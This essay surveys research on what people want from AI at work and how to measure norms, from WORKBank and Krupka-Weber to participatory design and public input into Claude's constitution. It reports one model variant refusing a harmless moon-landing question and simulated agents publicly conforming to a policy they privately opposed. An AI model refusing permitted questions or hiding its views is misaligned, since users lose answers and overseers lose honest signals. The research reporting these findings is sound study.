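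The capability ratings are now badly out of date, because Shao and colleagues collected their data between January and May 2025. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the kinds of work that WORKBank's participants most wanted to hand over. A reporter's task, for example, is to check several years of water-quality records against official guidance and prepare the material for a story. An agent earns credit for a chain of reasoning only if every step passes. With the same software tools, Claude Opus 4 scored 21.9% on the harder half of the test and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 45.9%.

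JobBench shows that AI has improved quickly at work people want to give away, although the best agent still failed more than half of it in May 2026. JobBench doesn't repeat the experts' ratings, so it can't show which tasks have changed zone. As AI improves, tasks in the R&D Opportunity zone move to Green Light, but tasks in the Low Priority zone move to Red Light. If AI became able to do everything in WORKBank and nobody's wishes changed, 44% of tasks would be in the Red Light zone. Wishes may well have changed too, since workers now have more experience with AI agents, but finding out would take a new survey.

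### Enjoyable work and unwanted manners

Workers in WORKBank mostly hoped AI would take repetitive tasks. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, found signs that it may affect tasks that are more enjoyable. They surveyed 202 workers about 171 tasks, asking 33 questions about what made each task meaningful or pointless. Tasks more exposed to AI, meaning those it could plausibly do or greatly speed up, scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom to decide how to do the work. Less exposed tasks involved more emotional awareness, meeting in person and building relationships.

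Exposure to AI doesn't mean that AI will take the enjoyable part of a job. An art director might enjoy choosing among layouts that software suggests, or she might spend her day correcting its ideas. The measure of exposure also comes from patents, which are better evidence of what inventors hope to do than of what happens in offices. Ranjit and colleagues counted differences as small as 0.1 points on a five-point scale, so the pattern could be real but small. They are right, though, that a study of job losses would miss this harm, because the art director would still be employed.

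The researchers also asked the workers what an AI system for each task should be like, and asked 197 developers how they would design it. Workers preferred systems that were straightforward, tolerant, practical and flexible, while developers leaned towards polite, strict, imaginative and determined ones. The two groups differed most on whether a system should be straightforward or polite, by an average of 1.6 points on a five-point scale in the 16 sectors where the difference was significant. They differed significantly on whether it should be practical or imaginative in only two sectors. Both groups wanted systems that were personalised, showed deep understanding and were open to challenge.

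A production engineer with a faulty machine probably wants a short checklist, and polite paragraphs only delay her. Strict software can do more damage than wordy software. A teacher may want to accept late coursework from a pupil who has been ill, and software that enforces the usual penalty takes away discretion that her role normally includes. But software shouldn't always follow workers' preferences. Someone who processes confidential records might find strict software annoying because it stops her from releasing something she shouldn't.

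The developers were mostly software, data and machine-learning engineers recruited online, and many may never have designed a system for the jobs they were rating. Their answers show what technical people consider good assistance, which may not be what any particular company builds.

### When a language model answers for people

Surveying workers in every occupation would be slow and expensive, so Ranjit and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to simulate ratings from workers and developers. This extended the ratings from 171 tasks to 10,131. The main comparison of exposed and less exposed tasks uses the simulated ratings, so it depends heavily on how reliable they are.

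On the five-point scale, GPT-4o's ratings differed from workers' ratings by 1.1 points on average, only slightly more than workers' ratings differed from each other. Adding the model's ratings to the workers' raised a standard measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, from 0.634 to 0.742. Part of this increase was an artefact, because agreement still rose by 0.079 when the researchers shuffled the model's ratings so that they no longer matched the right tasks. Nearly three-quarters of the increase therefore did not depend on which task each rating was for. The real ratings raised agreement significantly more than the shuffled ones, but the margin was small.

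Six of the seven differences between exposed and less exposed tasks held up when the analysis used only human ratings, including those for happiness and freedom. The difference for creativity did not. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that AI may affect work people enjoy and control than the claim that it threatens creative work in particular. The preference for straightforward over polite systems also appeared in the human answers.

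These checks cover only tasks that real workers had rated. The model could be worse at representing people in unusual occupations, because it has probably read less about them. Ranjit and colleagues also found that its ratings were more uniform and more optimistic than people's in some sectors. Uniformity is a serious weakness when people disagree as much as WORKBank's participants did. A model can give a plausible answer for a typical nurse, but a hospital also needs to hear from nurses who disagree and find out why. Language models could help researchers test a questionnaire or choose which tasks to study, but they shouldn't count as respondents when the purpose is to give people a say.

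### What Claude's users report

A survey is more informative when researchers can also see what respondents do, as in Anthropic's survey of Claude users. Users who delegated more to Claude were more optimistic than others about pay, job security, finding a new job, and the meaning, autonomy and human contact in their work.

This doesn't show that delegating improves people's prospects. People who like AI may be both more hopeful and more willing to hand it whole tasks. Anthropic tried to allow for this by comparing people who had used Claude for similar lengths of time, and the result barely changed. But that is a weak test, because people who have used Claude for the same length of time can still differ in how much they like AI. Workers with secure jobs may also feel freer to delegate. Managers made up 23% of respondents but 7% of American workers.

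The survey also included only people with at least five recent sessions, so it would have missed many of those most likely to have had a bad experience, such as people who had given up on Claude or lost the jobs they used it for. Only 12% of respondents were women, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers.

Most respondents, 68%, said they learned more with AI, and heavy delegators were about as likely to say so as everyone else. Anthropic accepts that this doesn't rule out a loss of skill from delegation, because people can learn new things while older skills fade. A programmer might learn about three unfamiliar systems in a month and not notice that she has become slower at finding faults on her own. The Polish colonoscopy study could test for such a loss only because it recorded how often doctors found growths without AI. A proper test would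 have people work without AI at the start and again some months later, and compare them with similar people who hadn't used it.

The survey is more reliable on what its respondents hope for. When Anthropic asked them to imagine a good economy ten years from now, over half hoped to work with AI on something meaningful, and just over half hoped it would take over the tedious parts of their jobs. A survey that made people choose between augmentation and automation would not have shown how many want augmentation for some tasks and automation for others.

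### Making people choose

Choice experiments can show what people would give up to get what they want, which ratings don't. They ask people to pick between options that differ in several ways at once. A breast clinic could ask women to choose between having two people read their scans, with a three-week wait, and having one person and software read them, with a one-week wait. By varying the waits and the number of cancers each option finds, the clinic could estimate how much longer women would wait to keep the second person.

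The best-known choice experiment about AI is the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a driverless car about to crash and asked whom it should spare. In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues published results from about 40 million decisions made around the world. The crashes combined features such as the number of people, their ages, and whether they were crossing legally in different ways, which let the researchers separate the effect of each one. If visitors spared a group 60% of the time when it was young and 40% of the time when it was old, with everything else balanced, the effect of youth would be 20 percentage points. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

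With enough data on people's choices, developers can train a model to predict what people would choose in new cases, and build a system that acts on those predictions. But visitors to the Moral Machine chose to take part, so their 40 million decisions aren't a representative sample. They also had to choose between two outcomes for each crash, so someone who thought a car should ignore age had no direct way to say so.

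Another difficulty is that people don't always make the same choice twice. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants could take part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six choices were repeated in every session, with the layout changed to disguise them. One study had 30 participants and another had 82.

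In one of the repeated choices, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly relative to support and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no such relative and had waited three. They also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work afterwards. 53% of answers favoured A, and the same people often changed their answer between sessions. Across the controversial cases in the two studies, about 10% to 18% of answers went against the participant's own usual choice. In the larger study's easy cases, where nearly everyone agreed, at most 1% did.

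Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the difference. The researchers excluded sessions in which someone failed an attention check. Participants in the larger study also had to confirm every choice, and they went back to change fewer than 2% of their answers to the repeated cases. People switched more often when they took longer or found the decision harder. They may have had no settled preference about these cases, or several conflicting ones.

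How much inconsistent answers affect a system depends on whose preferences it follows. Suppose 60% of people really favour patient A, but everyone gives the opposite answer 13% of the time. A survey would find about 57% in favour of A, which is still a clear majority. The problem would be bigger for a system designed to copy one doctor's judgement, because it might learn what she happened to think on the day she was asked. Boerstler and colleagues found that models trained on the same person's answers from different sessions made significantly different predictions. Asking people more than once would at least show developers which cases are hard, and the system could leave those to a person.

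### Wishes and behaviour

Usage data, like surveys, can mislead about what people want from AI. The ten occupations in WORKBank with the strongest desire for automation accounted for only 1.26% of Claude.ai usage in December 2024 and January 2025. Someone judging demand from usage alone would conclude that these workers didn't want help. The workers may not have meant what they said, but usage could also be low because some of the occupations are small, or because some workers didn't know what AI could do or had employers who didn't allow it.

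People also use technology they dislike. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac they had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27% in a year, while opinions of AI became more negative. In the same poll, 76% said they trusted AI only sometimes or hardly ever. Usage figures include people like a clerk whose manager installs an AI system, whether or not she wanted it. Even when people have a choice, they may act against their stated principles. In the driverless-car surveys, respondents approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save others, but were reluctant to buy one.

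Behaviour is most informative when people have a real choice and know what each option involves. A clinic with enough radiologists could let women choose between a quicker reading by one person with software and a slower one by two people, then compare their choices with their survey answers. It should also ask women why they chose as they did, because a woman who believes that clinics ought to provide two readers may pick the quicker reading only because she couldn't bear to wait.

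## Measuring the norms people share

An opinion survey can miss a norm because a norm depends partly on what people think others believe. Suppose all 20 radiologists in a breast clinic privately think it is wrong to approve the software's result without opening the scan. Each sees colleagues working quickly, assumes they accept the practice, and says nothing for fear of being the only one who objects. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. The Oregon landlords who thought other landlords were stricter than themselves are one example. In another, a 1993 study by Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller that *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarises, Princeton students rated how comfortable they and the average student were with drinking on campus. They rated themselves as less comfortable than the average student. The researchers could see that students underestimated each other's unease only because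 they asked both questions.

### Bicchieri's questions

Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang (2014), in *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices*, set out five questions for finding out why a practice persists. They wrote them to study child marriage, but the questions also work for radiologists who examine the whole scan before they open the software's result:

1. Do you do this?
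2. What do you gain or lose by doing it?
3. Out of 100 radiologists in your service, how many do it?
4. Should radiologists do it?
5. Out of 100 radiologists in your service, how many think radiologists should do it?

| Pattern of answers | Probable explanation | What would have to change to end the practice |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong practical reasons | Self-interest, or a custom that suits them | The costs and benefits |
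| People have strong moral beliefs of their own | A moral rule | What each person thinks is right |
| Neither is strong, but people think most others do it | A descriptive norm, such as driving on the right | What people think others do |
| People also think most others approve of it | A social norm | What people think others do and approve of |

The third and fifth questions have to name the group whose opinions matter to the respondent. A radiologist may care a great deal about what her colleagues think but very little about what radiologists abroad think.

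*Measuring Social Norms* (Bicchieri, 2016) recommends measuring what people do and believe before asking them to guess the results. Researchers can then pay for correct guesses, which encourages people to think about others instead of assuming that everyone agrees with them.

Bicchieri and Alex Chavez measured a fairness norm this way in an experiment where one person proposed how to divide $10 and another could accept or refuse. The proposer could offer an equal split, offer $2 and keep $8, or let a coin decide between the two. Of the people who received offers, 52% called the coin flip fair. The proposers, who earned $1 for each correct guess, guessed 79% on average. They also guessed that 10% would call the $8–$2 split fair, but 22% did. The proposers agreed that a fairness norm existed but were partly wrong about its content.

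Researchers can't pay people for accurate reports of their own moral beliefs, because they have nothing to check the reports against. Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough (2024), in *Measuring norms*, examine the risk that people will give answers that sound respectable instead of honest ones. One remedy is to use chance to hide each person's true answer. A hospital could ask its radiologists whether they ever approve a result without opening the scan, and have each one secretly toss a coin before answering. Those who get tails say yes whatever the truth, and those who get heads answer honestly. If 30 out of 100 say no, the hospital can estimate that about 60 never do it, without learning which individuals do. The coin toss makes the estimate less precise. With only 100 radiologists, chance could move it by nearly 20 points either way.

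Even honest answers to all five questions don't establish that expectations affect behaviour. A radiologist might know that her colleagues examine every scan and approve of doing so, yet do it purely because she thinks it's right. Bicchieri's last step is therefore to change the expectations in a short story, or vignette, and ask what the character would do. Suppose radiologists read about a Dr Evans and estimate the chance that she examines the whole scan first:

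| | 10% of her colleagues think she should | 90% think she should |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of her colleagues do it | 30% | 40% |
| 90% of her colleagues do it | 70% | 90% |

In these invented figures, colleagues' behaviour raises the chance by 40 or 50 points, and their approval raises it by only 10 or 20. A manager would therefore do better to show that most radiologists examine their scans than to remind everyone that they should. Bicchieri reports that in earlier experiments, too, what others do tends to matter more than what they approve of when the two expectations conflict. If all four estimates had been 90%, the practice wouldn't depend on expectations and so wouldn't be a social norm.

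### The Krupka-Weber method

Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, found a way to measure a norm in one round of questions:

1. Researchers describe a situation and list the actions someone could take.
2. Respondents rate each action as very socially inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate.
3. The researchers choose one action at random and pay a bonus to everyone who gave it the most common rating.
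4. They score the ratings −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and average them for each action.

The bonus encourages respondents to give the answer they expect from others, whatever they think themselves. They can't confer, so they need something they all know to guide them, such as a shared norm. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral option because respondents might have converged on it simply for being in the middle.

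Suppose 100 people rate a radiologist's decision to clear a woman's scan without a second opinion, and another 100 rate the same decision made by an AI.

| Rating | Score | Radiologist decides | AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very inappropriate | −1 | 10 people | 25 people |
| Somewhat inappropriate | −1/3 | 20 people | 35 people |
| Somewhat appropriate | 1/3 | 40 people | 25 people |
| Very appropriate | 1 | 30 people | 15 people |
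| **Mean score** | | **0.27** | **−0.13** |

For the radiologist, the first group's scores add up to −10 − 6.7 + 13.3 + 30, or about 26.7. Dividing by 100 gives a mean of 0.27. The second group's mean is 0.40 lower, a little over half the distance between neighbouring ratings, which moves the decision from mildly appropriate to mildly inappropriate. If the researchers picked this decision for the bonus, they would pay the 40 people in the first group who answered "somewhat appropriate" and the 35 in the second who answered "somewhat inappropriate".

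A mean rating doesn't show how much people agree. Krupka and Weber asked people to rate how appropriate different choices were in the dictator game, in which one person receives $10 and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. The mean ratings were almost the same for giving $4 (0.14) and giving all $10 (0.18). But 61% rated giving $4 "somewhat appropriate", while ratings of giving everything were split, with 43% choosing "very appropriate" and 26% "very inappropriate".

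The method can also detect different norms for actions with the same result. Giving the other person $2 out of $10 scored −0.44. Taking $3 from the other person when both started with $5 scored −0.67, although it also left them with $2. People could judge a decision to clear a scan differently depending on who made it, even if the result for the patient was the same.

Krupka and Weber then tested whether the scores explained what other people did with real money. They assumed that the value of an action *a* to the person choosing it is

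***u*(*a*) = *V*(π(*a*)) + γ*N*(*a*)**

where π(*a*) is the money she gets from the action, *V* is how much she values that money, *N*(*a*) is the action's appropriateness score, and γ is how much she cares about acting appropriately. Someone with a γ of zero takes the most money every time. They estimated that people would give up roughly $5 to do something socially appropriate instead of something inappropriate. That the scores help to explain real choices is the best reason to take them seriously.

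*Measuring social norm variation across contexts* (Huffman, Kohno and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison of giving and taking with 751 Americans and found the same difference. However, about half of those using the standard Krupka-Weber instructions misunderstood the task at first, and paying people made no significant difference to the ratings. The best predictor of behaviour came from simply asking people how appropriate each action was, although an earlier comparison cited in the paper had favoured Krupka and Weber's method. The simple question is cheaper, but it could work less well on controversial subjects, which may include replacing doctors with software, because people have more reason to hide their views.

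Measuring groups separately can also show where their norms differ. Krupka and Weber describe a study inside a company that compared the norms financial advisers and their supervisors held for dealing with clients. Advisers tended to be less satisfied with their jobs when they and their supervisors perceived different norms. A hospital could make the same comparison between radiologists and managers before it introduces software.

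### When a language model acts for someone

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) used the Krupka-Weber method in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* to test whether people apply the same norms to a person and to a language model acting for that person. Their two experiments had 2,658 participants from representative samples of the UK and the US.

In the first, 1,153 British participants rated all 11 ways of splitting £10 in whole pounds in the dictator game. Half rated the splits as made by a person, and half as made by a language model to which the person had delegated the decision. In the second, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it would be to reject each offer in the ultimatum game, where the player who receives an offer can reject it and leave both players with nothing. They rated this when both players were people, when a model made the offer, or when a model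 decided whether to reject it.

The table gives the effects as Cliff's delta. To calculate it, researchers pair every rating in the AI condition with every rating in the human condition, then take the share of pairs in which the AI-condition rating is higher minus the share in which it is lower. Zero means neither condition's ratings tend to be higher.

| What people rated | Role of the language model | Offers below half | Offers above half |
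|---|---|---|---|
| Making an offer that can't be refused | Makes the offer | −0.163 | −0.047 |
| Rejecting an offer | Makes the offer | −0.012 | 0.109 |
| Rejecting an offer | Rejects the offer | −0.043 | 0.016 |

People considered offers less appropriate when they came from a model and nobody could refuse them. Ratings were significantly lower for eight of the 11 splits, but the effect was modest. The largest drop, 0.21 points when the model gave away £4, is less than a third of the distance between neighbouring ratings.

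Second, people thought it more appropriate to reject an offer from a model than the same offer from a person, but only when the offer was generous. For offers of more than half, the ratings differed by 0.12 to 0.17 points. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that a generous offer from a model seems unfair to the person whose money the model is giving away.

Third, people didn't rate rejection significantly differently when a model did the rejecting. They seem more willing to let a model enforce fairness than to let it divide the money.

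People rated an equal split the most appropriate choice whether a person or a model made the decision, even though they rated the model's choices lower. The model's equal split lost 0.20 points, giving £4 lost 0.21 and giving £6 lost 0.12. In Krupka and Weber's American data, an equal split scored 0.87 and the next-best option 0.57, a gap too large for drops of this size to close. People apparently had the same idea of a fair division but were less comfortable with a model carrying it out. A developer who taught a model to copy the most approved human choice would therefore get the choice right, but people could still disapprove of the model making it.

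These ratings don't necessarily predict what people will do. Niszczota and Antoniou cite an experiment in which people were less likely to reject a high offer from AI than from a person, although their own participants rated rejecting the AI's offer as more appropriate. That experiment used repeated games, while theirs used a single decision, which may explain the difference. Dividing £10 is also very different from reading a mammogram. Still, a screening service could test whether people are more comfortable with software that challenges a radiologist's decision than with software that makes the first one.

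### Changing one feature at a time

When a survey asks whether clinics should share mammograms with AI companies, respondents have to imagine most of the details, and two people may disagree only because they imagined different ones. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, identifies the details that matter. Under this theory, a transfer of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting, and the transfer is described by five features.

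| Feature | Starting vignette | A change to test |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | A breast clinic | A company that stores the clinic's records |
| Recipient | The maker of the screening software | The patient's insurer |
| Subject | A woman who attended screening | A woman who has since died |
| Type of information | Her mammogram | Her home address |
| Condition of transfer | She agreed to it | The clinic told her but didn't ask |

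Researchers can show one group the starting vignette and another group a version with a single change. If the mean rating fell from 0.4 to −0.5 when only the recipient of the scan changed to an insurer, they would know that people objected to the insurer receiving it. If the insurer had also received the scan without consent, they couldn't tell which change had caused the fall.

But changing one feature at a time can miss how features interact. Consent might make sharing a scan with a software company acceptable but do little to excuse sharing it with an insurer. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since three versions of each feature would produce 243 vignettes. Researchers can instead give each respondent a few vignettes at random and compare averages across the whole set.

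The same technique works for features other than those in Nissenbaum's theory. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) studied how people are expected to react when someone breaks a norm. They took 450 scenarios from an existing collection of everyday situations, such as a coworker taking credit for another person's work, and varied how well the observer knew the offender. The 871 participants expected strangers to do nothing more often than people who knew the offender. Doing nothing made up 22% of expected reactions for close friends and relatives, 38% for acquaintances and coworkers, and 60% for strangers. Confrontation fell from 35% to 12.5% to 8% across the same groups. Changing the offender's gender made no reliable difference.

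Rai and colleagues also asked separately what observers would do and what they should do. People expected observers to gossip but didn't think they should. A designer who gave a workplace assistant only the answers about what observers would do might teach it to spread complaints about staff.

### Language models as norm predictors

If a language model could predict these ratings, developers could test thousands of situations without recruiting anyone. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues tested whether one could in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025). They used 555 combinations of a behaviour and a setting, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. They had ratings from 555 Americans on a scale from 0 to 9 and asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average for each combination.

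GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the average ratings and were closer to those averages than any single participant's ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96.0%. The comparison was rather unfair to the participants, because they gave their own ratings while the models had to predict the average, so a participant who knew what most Americans thought but disagreed would have counted as inaccurate.

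Some of the errors were large. GPT-4.5 gave a rating of 3.0 to waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated 7.7 on average, and 2.7 to reading in church, which people rated 6.4. Different models tended to make similar errors, so a developer couldn't rely on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes.

Matching the average also doesn't show that a model captures minority views. If 90% of people rate an action 8 and the other 10% rate it 2, the average is 7.4, and a model that answers 7.4 is 5.4 points away from the minority's rating. This problem would be hard to detect in these data because each combination had about 40 ratings, and a group making up a tenth of the sample would supply only about four of them.

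Models may also be less reliable on unfamiliar situations. People have written about behaviour in churches and on buses for generations, and Strimling and colleagues based their scenarios on a 1974 study. People have written far less about whether software should be allowed to clear a mammogram by itself. A model might give a confident answer based on the norms for radiologists, even though people may not apply those norms to software.

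Models do worse at predicting how people react to one another. Rai and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models predicted too much punishment and too little restraint, and they matched people less well as the observer became more distant from the offender. Their answers also varied less than people's. A company that used such a model to moderate an online forum might punish remarks that most members would ignore.

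Results are mixed on whether models can predict what people think others believe. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) reports that they can for climate policy. But *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) describes simulated groups in which 80% of the AI agents privately opposed a policy. After a discussion in which most agents went along with the policy, the researchers asked the opponents how many others shared their view. Their average estimates ranged from 42% to 66%, depending on the model. The agents had mistaken public agreement for private support, much as people do in pluralistic ignorance. Asking a simulated workforce what it thinks could therefore reproduce the mistake that a norm survey is supposed to find.

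### Limits of norm measurement

Paying people to match the most common answer gives those who disagree a reason to hide their views. If 30 of 100 patients object strongly to software clearing scans but know that most people accept it, all 30 can earn the bonus by calling it appropriate. The result may describe the norm correctly but omit their objections. If most patients are wrong about what others think, the method will measure their shared mistake. A service that also wants to know what patients would accept has to ask for their own views.

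There may be no norm for a new technology. Respondents still have to choose a rating and still want the bonus, so they may converge on whatever else stands out. Huffman and colleagues cite an experiment that added visual labels to the rating task. The labels made little difference where a clear norm existed but could influence answers where none did. The division of opinion over giving away all $10 suggests checking how widely the answers spread before trusting the mean. A service could also reword the question or repeat it after six months. If the most common answer changed easily, it would be too early to design a system that treats it as the public's settled expectation.

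A clear and stable norm can still be unjust. Bicchieri and colleagues developed their questions to help end child marriage, which in some communities may meet every criterion for a social norm. They want to know what sustains the practice because the remedy depends on the cause. Where parents wrongly believe that nearly everyone else approves, making people's real views public can weaken the norm. The same could be true in a hospital where every radiologist thinks she is the only one uneasy about approving scans without looking at them.

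## Involving people in design and in deliberation

A hospital could learn from a norm survey that its radiologists are uneasy about approving scans without looking at them, but the survey wouldn't give the radiologists a way to fix the problem. People who answer surveys judge options that someone else has chosen, while people who take part in the design can suggest new ones. Radiologists who had been asked only whether to keep or remove the software might, if they helped design it, propose that it hide its result until they have recorded their own.

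Taking part can also give people time to learn. A woman who fills in a questionnaire in two minutes might answer differently after a weekend of questioning radiologists and software makers. Participants may share in making the decision, which survey respondents never do. But learning about a decision doesn't guarantee any power over it, since a hospital can let patients study its software for months and then ignore their views.

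### Scandinavian unions and workplace computers

Participatory design, in which the people affected by a system share in decisions about it, began largely with trade unions. In 1970, the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union decided to do its own research on the computer systems that employers were bringing into factories. Ehn writes in *Scandinavian Design* that the first plan failed because researchers did the studies and union members couldn't apply the findings to their daily work. The union then changed the plan so that local branches chose the problems, groups of members met at least twice a week to investigate them, and the researchers helped.

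The project's best-known result was a series of "data agreements". A 1975 national agreement required Norwegian employers to tell workers' representatives about planned computer systems, in language non-specialists could understand, before putting decisions into effect. Workers could also appoint "data shop stewards" to deal with these systems.

A Swedish case shows why a seat on a committee may not give workers enough influence. In 1974, the state railway told the union that it would introduce a planning system called ISA-KLAR at workshops including its locomotive repair shop in Örebro. The system broke each repair into small steps, such as fetching two tools, crawling into position and removing a cotter pin, and specified their order and timing. Management put at least one union representative on each of its project groups. After two years, the union still felt it had too little information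 and influence, so it formed its own group of 14 people and asked researchers from the DEMOS project for help.

The union first wanted the researchers only to check the timings. In discussion, the union and the researchers agreed that a bigger question was whether the system would leave skilled repairers simply following instructions. Management's groups had never discussed who should plan the work, and Ehn calls the union's chances of influencing that decision through those groups "more or less illusory". With support from its national organisation, the union demanded that the system stop until the two sides had agreed how to design and use it.

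Management accepted. New planning groups, each with two repair workers, a supervisor and a technician, proposed that every worker should learn the whole repair and that teams should plan their own work. A report ten years later found that the union's ideas still had influence at Örebro. It also mentioned a new managing director who largely shared those ideas, so participation may not be the only reason they lasted.

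### Designing the tools themselves

Unions had learned to influence how employers introduced computers, but the available systems often gave them little choice. The UTOPIA project, which began in 1981, tried to design better systems for newspapers. *Designing Democracy* (Lundin, 2005) describes how the project brought computer scientists together with unions representing about 120,000 printers, typographers and other skilled workers in the Nordic countries. Most of the money came from the Swedish Centre for Working Life, a research institute funded by a tax on employers' wage bills.

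The designers began by interviewing the graphic workers and drawing diagrams of how information moved through their work, but this went badly. The project improved when the designers built mock-ups and the workers used them to lay out pages. A typographer may struggle to explain how she judges a page but can easily show where a mock-up gets in her way. The workers also visited laboratories and suppliers to learn what computers could do, while the designers learned about typography.

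Several newspapers tested the resulting system, but the supplier ran short of money and sold the rights to a company that was mainly interested in image processing. The project's list of requirements, published in 1983, was more useful to the unions, which used it in negotiations over new technology. Lundin quotes an observer who noted in 1990 that Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupations far more than those in English-speaking countries. Strong unions and employment laws could explain this even if UTOPIA had no effect.

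UTOPIA's methods spread much further than its politics. Bødker and Ehn write in *Co-operative Design* that its cheap prototypes and early sessions with users have greatly influenced the design of information technology. A company can adopt both without giving its workers any control. Ehn, who led the project, accepted that ordinary businesses lacked the conditions for such work, because workers, union staff and researchers rarely had the resources to collaborate for years.

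### Consultation, joint design and veto

People can have very different amounts of power in a design process, for example when a hospital involves its radiologists in a plan to use screening software.

| Kind of say | What the radiologists can do | What the hospital can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Comment on the plan | Go ahead unchanged |
| Joint design | Help decide which scans the software reads and when its marks appear | Reject the design or use it differently |
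| Veto | Stop the plan, or one part of it | Offer another plan |

Sweden's Joint Regulation Act of 1977 gave unions a strong form of consultation. Employers had to share the relevant documents and negotiate before making major changes in production, but if the two sides couldn't agree, the employer decided. Norway's Work Environment Act of the same year gave workers a veto over a narrower matter by letting them stop production that endangered their health.

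An individual can also hold a veto. The agreement that ended the Hollywood writers' strike in 2023 barred studios from requiring writers to use AI. This protects a writer from having to use a tool she distrusts, but it doesn't let her design a better one. Joint design lets workers shape a tool but doesn't give them control over its use, so the radiologists could spend a year improving the software and the hospital could then use it to replace them.

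### Letting people's models vote

In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tried to give people a continuing say in an algorithm's decisions. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh whose volunteers carry surplus food from donors such as grocery shops to organisations that feed people. Someone had to choose which organisation received each donation. The nearest organisation would save the volunteer time, but one farther away might serve a poorer neighbourhood or have gone longer without a delivery.

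The participants came from the four groups with a stake in that choice: donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff. The procedure had four main steps:

1. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance, poverty and the time since their last donation.
2. A computer learned from each person's answers how much weight she gave to each feature. Participants could also write a scoring rule themselves.
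3. Participants examined the models and chose the one that represented them best.
4. For each new donation, every participant's model ranked the recipients, and the algorithm combined the rankings as votes.

Suppose a bakery offers 50 loaves. A volunteer's model might rank a shelter two miles away first, while a recipient's model might prefer a food pantry eight miles away in a poorer area. Both people's views count even if they aren't there. Staff votes counted more than other groups' votes because participants thought they should.

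Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs. Lee and colleagues report that taking part made participants see the procedure as fairer, and that the resulting algorithm distributed donations more fairly. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the charity's staff had been making decisions. But the participants were a small group who gave the researchers a lot of their time, and people with less time or less interest in the charity might have built models they trusted less.

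Letting people inspect their models is a useful safeguard, since their answers to difficult comparisons can change from one day to the next. But someone who can only compare recipients can't suggest that the charity hire a driver to make distance matter less. Samantha Robertson and Niloufar Salehi put this objection in the title of their 2020 paper, *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* A model that votes on someone's behalf also can't raise a new concern when circumstances change, so the charity would need to bring people back from time to time.

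### Public input into Claude's rules

A chatbot has too many users for each to build a model, but the public can help write its rules. Anthropic trains Claude partly with a constitution, a list of principles for choosing between possible answers. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to find out what would happen if the public wrote one. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They left out people unfamiliar with generative AI because earlier trials without this filter had produced poor data.

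Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and anything offensive or irrelevant. The researchers then chose statements that were popular with both of the main opinion groups, and stopped at 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution. About half of the concepts in the public's document and Anthropic's overlapped. The public emphasized impartiality and accessibility for disabled people more than Anthropic did, and wrote more about what AI should do than about what it should avoid.

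The moderation shows how much power the organisers kept. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because rewriting a constitution couldn't give the model that ability. That was reasonable for training a chatbot, but the person who wrote the statement may have wanted Anthropic to build something different.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using a public constitution and the other Anthropic's. The public version did about as well as the Anthropic version in tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. In 500 comparisons, people's ratings showed no significant difference in helpfulness. They rated the Anthropic version slightly more harmless, by 22 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 53% of comparisons. When asked whether the moon landing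 was faked, the public version explained why scientists think it was real, while the Anthropic version refused to answer.

These tests don't show that the public got the model it asked for. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well a model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a particular principle. The people who compared the models were also hired separately, so their ratings don't show whether the original participants would have recognised their wishes in the model.

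*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The selection method gives some protection, because strong opposition from either opinion group can exclude a statement, but it wouldn't protect people who are too few to form a group. If 2% of participants used a screen reader, they could all vote against a statement and barely change its score. In this case the wider public did support accessibility, and Anthropic later said it had added one principle, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models because of this research.

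### Public input into OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts, explained their rankings and wrote criteria for a good answer, but they didn't review the Model Spec itself. They had to read English but could explain their views in their own language.

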